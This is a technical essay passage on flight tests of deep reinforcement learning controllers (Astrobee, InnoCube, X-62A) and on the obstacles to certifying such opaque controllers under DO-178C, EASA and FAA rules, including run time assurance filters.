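Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe the training in a companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*. They used PPO with 10,000 simulated robots at once and a curriculum that made the task harder as the robots improved. At first, every robot had to move to the same point. Over 22 levels, the targets and the robots' mass varied more and more.

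In simulation, the controller chosen for the flight, which was trained with a curriculum, stopped within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target in 92% of manoeuvres, compared with less than 10% for a controller trained without one. An 8% failure rate would be unacceptable on an aircraft without a good backup.

Astrobee's software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place, if the position error exceeded a set limit. This resembles a simplex filter, except that it responds to an error after it occurs instead of predicting it. The approach works for a slow robot that can stop in mid-air.

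The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres. The standard controller had to take over as backup during one of them, when the first attempt to dock failed. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the network's commands may have been reasonable for the position estimate it received.

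One failure in eight trials is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, so the flight cannot show whether the controller did better or worse than in simulation.

The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one in simulation and on the ground, and in flight it stopped short of its first target, though within the permitted error. Stewart and colleagues hoped that it would cope better with changes in mass, but in simulations with 7 kg removed from the 9 kg robot, it was about as robust as the standard controller. The experiment shows that a network trained on the ground can fly a robot in space, but it does not yet give a reason to prefer such a network to a standard controller.

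### InnoCube in orbit

The 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube carries three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had a network set the torque on each wheel once per second. An earlier project on another satellite, OPS-SAT, planned to add learned corrections to a PID controller but never tested the complete loop in orbit.

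The team trained the network with a variant of PPO, randomly varying the satellite's moments of inertia, sensor noise and other conditions. On 30 October 2025, a first version turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds. The team then trained the network for another billion simulated seconds, about 32 years, to keep the rate of rotation within new limits.

A separate program called the Safety Cage protected InnoCube by limiting the torque and speed of its wheels and monitoring its rotation rate. If the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the program would have switched off the network and left the satellite to drift. The satellite has solar panels on all four long sides, so it can tumble without running out of power. A deputy spacecraft closing on its chief needs a more active backup, because it would keep moving towards the chief if its controller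 switched off.

The next table compares two series of manoeuvres in orbit with simulations of the same manoeuvres. The times show how long the satellite took to settle within 1 degree of its target on every axis.

| | Seven turns, six of them identical | Six different turns |
|---|---|---|
| Network, simulated: average time | 34 s | 50 s |
| Network, in orbit: average time | 66 s | 87 s |
| Network, in orbit: turns that settled | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
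| Conventional controller, in orbit: turns that settled | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

The network took nearly twice as long in orbit as in simulation. The wheels probably explain much of the difference. They responded unreliably at low speeds, and one did not respond to the network's commands for several seconds and then jumped to a new speed. A wheel could also take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left these behaviors out of the simulator to see whether the network could cope with surprises, and it did.

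The comparison with the conventional controller is less informative, because engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present its results as context rather than as a direct comparison.

The satellite also had no accurate measurement of its true orientation during these tests. It estimated how far it had turned by adding up the rotation rates from its gyroscopes. If a gyroscope had a constant error of 0.02 degrees per second, the satellite would drift by 1.2 degrees in a minute while its data showed no rotation. The results therefore show that the network can control the estimated orientation to within 1 degree, but not that the satellite pointed that accurately.

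The Safety Cage never had to intervene in the thirteen manoeuvres. If the manoeuvres were independent, this result rules out only intervention rates above about 21%. Their independence is doubtful, because each series took place within 15 minutes, with the same wheels at nearly the same temperature.

### Fighter aircraft with a pilot on board

AI agents have also flown full-size fighter aircraft, but the published accounts contain much less technical detail. Since 2022, AI agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified for research. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a May 2024 flight in which the aircraft carried the Secretary of the Air Force at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued another jet.

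*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62 towards other aircraft in tests in April 2026. The agents completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. A photograph shows the school's director of research and the commander of a flight test squadron leaving for one of the missions, which suggests that the aircraft carried a crew who could take over.

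A parallel set of tests covered safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators. The rules sound like run time assurance, but the Air Force release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), does not explain how they work or how often they intervened. It also does not say whether the agents moved the control surfaces directly or only set a course for the aircraft's own flight controls to follow.

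The X-62A is one of a kind, but the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have since fitted ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them, under a programme called VENOM. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that test pilots began flying the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that everything worked, and that agents took control about a month later.

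DARPA (2026) announced in July that the agent can control the flight and that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a single switch. The equipment does not change the F-16's core software. If the agent's commands pass through that software, the software's usual limits would still apply, but the announcement does not confirm this or mention whether Auto GCAS was active as a further safeguard.

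The Air Force and DARPA did not explain in their announcements how the agents were trained. The agents may have used DRL, but the two announcements do not confirm it, so the flights should not count as evidence for DRL in particular. The drone, Astrobee and InnoCube experiments used smaller vehicles, but their training methods and results are public.

### What a safety pilot changes

A successful flight with a safety pilot shows that the network can run on the aircraft's computer, read its real sensors and keep the aircraft stable under the conditions flown. It can also reveal effects that the simulator left out, as the drone tests did. But because the pilot could take over, a flight without an accident doesn't show that the network would be safe on its own.

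If a controller issued a dangerous command once every 100 hours and the pilot corrected 99 out of 100 in time, the aircraft would have an accident about once every 10,000 hours. A 100-hour test programme would then have a 99% chance of ending without an accident. Without the pilot, the same controller would cause an accident every 100 hours on average.

A more useful measure is how often the pilot had to take over. If the pilot never intervened in 100 hours, the formula from the start of this section applies to the network alone and gives an upper limit of about one intervention every 33 hours. A careful pilot may take over before it is clear whether the network would have recovered, so some interventions may not be real failures. But engineers who leave these interventions out of the count may overlook the most important cases.

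To protect the pilot, the team will also avoid testing in states that would leave the pilot too little time to notice a problem, take control and recover. If a learned controller put its aircraft into a dive like the one that Auto GCAS stopped over Arizona, the pilot would have time to recover at high altitude but not close to the ground.

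## Why an opaque controller is hard to certify

The learned controllers in the previous section flew as experiments. Most had a human pilot or a trusted controller ready to take over, and none carried paying passengers. Before an airliner can carry paying passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the design is safe, and much of the evidence concerns software. The accepted methods for producing this evidence assume that engineers wrote the software to meet stated requirements.

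### Failure classes and software levels

Certification starts with engineers listing the ways each aircraft function could fail, as Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace*. The engineers then classify each failure by its effect and give it a maximum probability per flight hour. The class also determines the design assurance level, which sets how much evidence the manufacturer needs under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. The table shows the usual figures for large airliners.

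| Failure class | Maximum rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | no requirement |

The rates apply to the whole function. Software has no failure rate of its own in this scheme, because it doesn't wear out. A fault in the code gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for the engineers' work, such as reviewing the requirements and testing the code against them.

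The level depends on what the software does in the aircraft. Luettig and colleagues built a neural network system that identifies which light or other device is attached to an aircraft's electronics. The system would be level D in cabin lighting but level A in emergency lighting. Flight control software that could cause the loss of an airliner is also level A.

DO-178C also requires traceability. Each requirement is linked to more detailed requirements, then to code and tests, so an engineer can find out why any line of code is there. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fails for neural networks. Training produces the behaviour without a written requirement for each part of it, and nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement.

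They also reject the common belief that networks behave randomly, because a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Regulators could repeat any test exactly but would still not know what the network does on inputs they hadn't tested.

### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has run. Untested code may mean that a test is missing or that the code includes a function nobody asked for. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, so engineers can't use coverage to find these problems in the network.

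One requirement for the docking problem shows why. When the deputy is closing on the chief faster than the speed limit, it must brake. If v is the closing speed and L the limit, a conventional program could compute the acceleration towards the chief as

if v > L: acceleration = −0.5 × (v − L)

otherwise: acceleration = 0.1 × (L − v)

A network with two hidden neurons can do exactly the same:

h₁ = ReLU(v − L)

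h₂ = ReLU(L − v)

acceleration = 0.1 × h₂ − 0.5 × h₁

Suppose engineers test both controllers at a distance of 10 m and a closing speed of 0.15 m/s, where the speed limit is 0.22 m/s. Both correctly command a gentle acceleration of 0.007 m/s². The braking line in the conventional program has not run, so the coverage report shows a gap and the engineers add a test above the limit.

The network's code has only one decision, inside the ReLU function. The test runs this function twice, with a negative input for h₁ and a positive input for h₂. This covers both outcomes of the decision, so coverage is complete even by the standard for level A.

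If training had produced a weight of +0.5 instead of −0.5, the test would give the same acceleration and the same full coverage. But at 0.3 m/s, already 0.08 m/s over the limit, the deputy would accelerate towards the chief at 0.04 m/s².

A competent team would test above the limit anyway, because the requirement mentions it. With a network, though, they can no longer rely on coverage to show that they forgot. They could instead require every neuron to be active in one test and inactive in another, which takes two tests in this example. In a realistic network, this would still miss most combinations of active and inactive neurons, since even two layers of 20 neurons have about a trillion.

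The FAA, the US aviation regulator, and NASA have supported a less prescriptive alternative called the Overarching Properties. According to Luettig and colleagues, an applicant must show that the defined behaviour is the desired one, that the implementation matches it, and that any part not needed for the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect. In conventional code, engineers can find an unneeded function and delete it. No neuron in a network belongs to just one requirement, so engineers cannot check the parts separately. A closed-loop proof avoids this problem because it bounds what all the neurons can do together, but only for the properties and states it covers.

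### Explaining individual commands

Some researchers try to make the network less opaque by explaining its commands. One method, feature attribution, assigns each of the network's inputs a share of the responsibility for a single command. A common version uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from a baseline state, switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values, and records how much each switch changes the command. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order of switching.

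The correct docking controller above brakes at 10 m and 0.3 m/s. To explain why, we can compare this state with a baseline of 100 m and 0.2 m/s. From the baseline to this state, the controller's command changes from +0.021 to −0.040 m/s², a total change of about −0.060 m/s².

| Order of switching | Change due to distance | Change due to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | −0.018 | −0.042 |
| Speed first | −0.050 | −0.010 |
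| Average | −0.034 | −0.026 |

According to this explanation, the deputy brakes mostly because the chief is close, and partly because the deputy is moving faster than in the baseline. An engineer would be worried if the Moon's orbital position had received the most credit. But the calculation used the controller's commands in only four states. Another controller could give the same commands in those states but accelerate when the deputy is moving at 0.25 m/s, and its explanation would be identical. The explanation also depends on the baseline. If the baseline distance were 10 m, distance would get no credit.

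In a drone experiment, Bøhn and colleagues used a simpler form of this analysis, changing their network's inputs one at a time. They found that the network reacted strongly to pitch errors and failed to adjust for airspeed.

Both findings give engineers something specific to investigate. A controller that reacts strongly, for example, usually tolerates less delay. But the analysis does not show whether the drone would remain stable at high speed. To find out, engineers would have to test the drone at that speed or prove whether it is stable.

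Explanations can also increase trust without improving safety. DARPA's research programme on explainable AI found that people prefer systems that explain their decisions, but this preference doesn't show that those systems are safer. A clear explanation of a wrong command could make a pilot slower to override it.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A more ambitious approach replaces the network with a controller people can read. VIPER, a 2018 method, copies a trained policy into a decision tree, which selects a command through a series of simple tests, such as whether the speed is above 0.22 m/s.

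First, the network flies the vehicle and a program fits a decision tree to its commands. The tree's mistakes will take the vehicle to states the network seldom visited, so the tree then flies the vehicle, and the program records the command the network would have given in each state. The program adds these states and commands to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong command does more harm. The weight is the difference between the predicted returns of the best and worst commands. Far from the chief, these returns might be 3.00 and 2.95, which gives a weight of 0.05. Close to the chief, they might be 1 and −1, which gives a weight of 2, so a mismatch between the program and the network there counts forty times as much in training.

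The resulting tree can be large. Each test in the tree compares one input with a fixed number, so the tree has to approximate the sloping speed limit with steps. At distances between 100 m and 10 m, it needs 19 steps to stay below the limit but within 0.01 m/s of it. It needs far more if its inputs are positions and velocities instead of distance and speed. VIPER also requires a finite list of commands, but the docking thrusters can produce any force up to 1 N.

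Engineers can verify the tree directly, but the result is evidence about the vehicle's controller only if the vehicle flies with the tree, which may perform less well than the network. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, even if their outputs match in 99% of timesteps. In a five-minute approach with one-second timesteps, they would still differ in three steps. Three seconds of full thrust can add 0.25 m/s to the deputy's speed, which is more than the speed limit next to the chief.

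Engineers can skip the copying step by training a controller that is easy to verify from the start, as Kresse and colleagues did with their circuits. A circuit with thousands of lookup tables is not much easier for a person to read than a network, but a verifier can work out its exact command in each cell, which matters more than readability for showing that a requirement holds.

### Learning assurance in Europe

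The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded to these problems with learning assurance: planned actions that give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements in conditions it was not trained on. EASA took the first major step towards learning assurance in a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss autonomous flight start-up.

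Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. In outline, engineers have to:

1. define what the model must do and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate;
2. collect separate data for training, validation and testing, and show that they represent those conditions;
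3. train the model and check it against the validation data;
4. test it on independent data and put a bound on its errors with new inputs;
5. transfer it to the aircraft's computer and show that this has not degraded it;
6. integrate it with the other systems and test the whole against its requirements.

This works best for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. It suits DRL less well because the second step has no data to review before training, as the policy generates its own. Early in training, when the deputy flies badly, these data look nothing like normal operation. Engineers would instead have to examine the simulator, the starting states and the ranges of physical parameters. Much can go wrong in these, as the simulator for Bøhn's drone shows.

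In the fourth step, there is no correct thrust to compare each command with, so engineers can only check whether the whole flight meets its requirements. Random test flights, like the docking simulations, could also miss a small region of bad states, which weakens any bound based on them.

EASA's MLEAP project, funded by the EU research programme Horizon Europe and completed in 2024, looked for practical methods for the hardest parts of the W, including data completeness, generalisation and robustness. None of its three test cases was a controller trained by reinforcement learning, although one was ACAS Xu, whose networks imitate a precomputed table.

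According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only machine-learning models trained offline with supervised learning, and none at level A or B. For now, this rules out DRL for an airliner's flight controls, both because DRL is not supervised learning and because those controls fall under level A or B.

### What the European documents cover

EASA's concept papers are not binding. Issue 02, published in March 2024, leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) added it in a draft called Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) still listed the draft as proposed in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

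The draft also covers Level 3, EASA's term for AI that acts with little or no human intervention. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions, and at Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight. These levels describe authority and are separate from the design assurance levels A to D. A learned flight controller would presumably be at Level 2 or higher, because no pilot can approve ten commands a second.

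According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the draft's opening chapters, EASA would use the operational design domain as a stand-in for traceability. Engineers could not trace a command to a requirement, but they could show that it occurred within the conditions they had declared and tested. This helps establish whether the evidence applies to a given flight. It does not show that the command was right, since the faulty two-neuron controller is also within its declared conditions when it speeds up.

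The other idea is to give credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That might help a system like Auto GCAS, which acts when an aircraft is about to crash anyway, but probably not a learned autopilot that replaces a conventional one with a good safety record.

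Binding rules are taking longer. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires such rules for aviation. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will come later.

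By September 2026, the comment period had closed but EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA, by contrast, wants to learn from real applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap contains principles and a strategy but no detailed certification rules. The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. It will begin with learned systems in less critical roles. A DRL controller whose training has ended counts as learned, but flight control is rarely a less critical role.

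The leading American example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is rated level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the two agreed on how to show that it complies with the rules. The FAA did not treat the network's being only one part of a larger program as a reason to relax any standards. This is a useful precedent for machine learning, but a bad recommendation only wastes fuel or time, which is far less serious than the loss of the aircraft that can result from a bad elevator command.

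An international working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to avoid two sets of rules. The first version covers only levels C and D, and Luettig and colleagues describe its initial focus as supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026. EASA's September overview of its AI work does not mention the standard, so it does not show whether the standard appeared on time.

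| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published 2024, not binding | left for later |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft; comments closed in August | included |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposal; responses to comments pending in September | to be added later |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | first version due in mid-2026, levels C and D only | initial focus on supervised learning |
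| FAA roadmap | published 2024, no detailed rules | no specific rules |

Only a non-binding draft covers reinforcement learning, so a manufacturer that wants to certify a DRL controller would have to negotiate the evidence case by case. EASA uses special conditions for this, and the FAA uses issue papers like the one for Collins.

The two regulators also disagree about the joint standard. The FAA objects that it focuses on how engineers develop a model and not enough on the finished model. The docking study by Hamilton and colleagues supports this objection. In that study, groups of ten identically trained DRL controllers docked in anything from 68% to 93% of test runs. Regulators can therefore learn little about the particular network that will fly from even good documentation of its training.

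The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model, but some of these fit DRL poorly too. Precision, for example, measures how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data, but a DRL controller has no expected outputs. Sensitivity, the change in output when an input changes slightly, is easier to assess because a verifier can bound it for a whole region of states.

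Bezzecchi and colleagues urge the regulators to finish the common standard, recognise each other's findings and review some early projects together. Otherwise, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. Even if agreement reduced the paperwork, the evidence needed to certify DRL would still be missing.

### A proposal for reinforcement learning

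In *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (2024), Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology draft requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. They assign each application a level from A to D according to the harm it could cause and its authority over the human operator. The table gives some of their requirements for methods that use neural networks.

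| Level | Evidence about behaviour | Training environment | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | examples of success in expected cases | applicant declares that it is realistic | applicant declares that nothing has got worse |
| C | examples that fairly represent the operating range | simulator with proven similarity to reality | extensive robustness tests |
| B | use only in tested combinations of state and action | main uncertainties identified and tested | retraining requires new certification |
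| A | use only in tested combinations of state and action | real operation or high-fidelity simulator, with all uncertainties tested | any change requires new certification |

An applicant at one level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend Shapley values and similar methods as aids, but accept that these methods can't fully explain or predict what a deep network will do. They therefore restrict such networks to tested combinations at levels A and B.

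Taken literally, this restriction would ban DRL from flight control, because an aircraft almost never returns to exactly the same state. If "tested" instead means one test in each cell of a grid, twelve state variables with 100 intervals each give 10²⁴ cells, and a computer running a million tests per second would need more than 30 billion years to test them all. One test would also cover its whole cell only if the controller gave the same command throughout the cell, as it does when engineers round the network's inputs.

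Proofs would serve the rule's purpose better than tests, because they cover whole regions of states. Ribeiro and colleagues' requirements do not include proof as an alternative to testing, but it could be a natural addition.

At levels A and B, they also want applicants to show that the controller does not enter a temporarily bad state to reach a better one. This requirement is sensible for a vehicle on a routine approach, but it would need careful wording for the spinning F-18, which had to lose about 4,000 feet before it recovered.

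The rule on updates would be expensive but is hard to avoid, since retraining can change a network's behaviour for any input. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues warn that developers of air traffic systems who consider certification late may have to redesign their systems, and recommend designing for certification from the start. Design for verification applies the same idea to a flight controller.

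Ribeiro and colleagues describe their framework as a first step, and plan to try it on real applications and work with regulators to extend it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers another starting point, a step-by-step method for building a safety argument around a learned component. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision, a task quite different from flying an airliner.

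### The pilots' objection to black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box AI is unsuitable for safety-critical roles. It argues that people must be able to understand and track the inputs, processing and decisions of AI in these roles. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and human operators to remain the only decision-makers.

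Engineers can read the source code of a conventional autopilot, and so can investigators after an accident. With a neural network whose weights were fixed, investigators could replay the recorded inputs and reproduce each command exactly, but they could not say why the network gave those commands or which other situations would produce the same mistake.

A proof that the aircraft stays within its limits would meet part of the objection by showing that the system is safe in specified conditions, but its processing would be just as hard to understand. The association's demand that humans make all the decisions is stronger, and no evidence about a controller would satisfy it if the controller had its own authority.

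EASA shares some of this caution. It told Halldale that its proposal at first limits how critical an AI system can be, and bars certified systems from learning in operation. The head of training at a flight school says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035.

### Certifying the filter instead

Run time assurance (RTA) lets engineers use an opaque network without certifying it to the level that the function requires. They certify the filter and the backup controller to that level instead, and treat the network as a part that may fail. ASTM F3269, an industry standard originally written for unmanned aircraft, describes this architecture for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by conventional means.

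The arithmetic is attractive. If every dangerous command that gets past the filter causes an accident, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the filter misses one

Suppose the filter misses one in 100,000 dangerous commands. To meet the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the network may issue a dangerous command at most once every 10,000 hours. By the rule of three from the previous section, about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command would support this rate with 95% confidence, whereas a network without the filter would need three billion hours without a catastrophic failure.

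Even with a filter, the network still has to be good. The docking controllers that depended most on their filter triggered it in 137 of 483 one-second timesteps, or about 1,000 times an hour. If each intervention prevented an accident, the filter could miss only about one in a trillion. Most were probably less urgent, but a manufacturer would have to show that.

The multiplication is also valid only if the two parts fail independently. If the network and the filter use the same position sensor, one faulty reading can cause a dangerous command and hide the danger from the filter. They may need separate sensors, and the network must not be able to slow down or crash the filter's computer. The filter's software can also be demanding, since an ASIF has to solve an optimisation problem before the next command is due.

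Even a perfect filter protects only against the hazards its designers included. One that prevents collisions will not stop a controller from wasting fuel, and one that enforces all the limits may keep the aircraft from ever reaching the runway. The filter also needs a safe fallback, such as levelling off and circling when the aircraft is at high altitude. A few metres above the runway, there may be no time to hand over to a backup controller.

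Regulators have not settled how far they would lower the network's level. Civil standards allow independent parts of a system to have different levels, within limits. If a catastrophic accident would require both parts to fail, one can be at level A, while the other usually has to be at level C or higher. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. Read strictly, this means the network cannot have a lower level for now, though it may only mean that an independent filter has to justify one.

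Even at level C, the network would need its own evidence. The joint standard should eventually define that evidence for supervised learning, but a DRL controller would still need a special agreement with the regulator.

### Military aircraft and spacecraft

None of this applied directly to the fighter flights in the previous section, because military aircraft do not need a civil certificate. In the United States, the armed services approve their own aircraft. A military authority can accept a known risk for a particular aircraft, crew and test area, which a civil regulator cannot do for an airliner. Permission to fly the X-62A with a learned controller is therefore not a precedent for civil certification.

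In Europe, each member state is responsible for its own military aviation, as EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) confirms. But some manufacturers apply for EASA certification of military aircraft based on civil designs, under the motto "as civil as possible, as military as needed". The civil limits on machine learning could therefore matter for those aircraft.

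Satellites need no airworthiness certificate. Researchers could test a learned controller in orbit on the InnoCube satellite because a failed manoeuvre would mainly have endangered that satellite.
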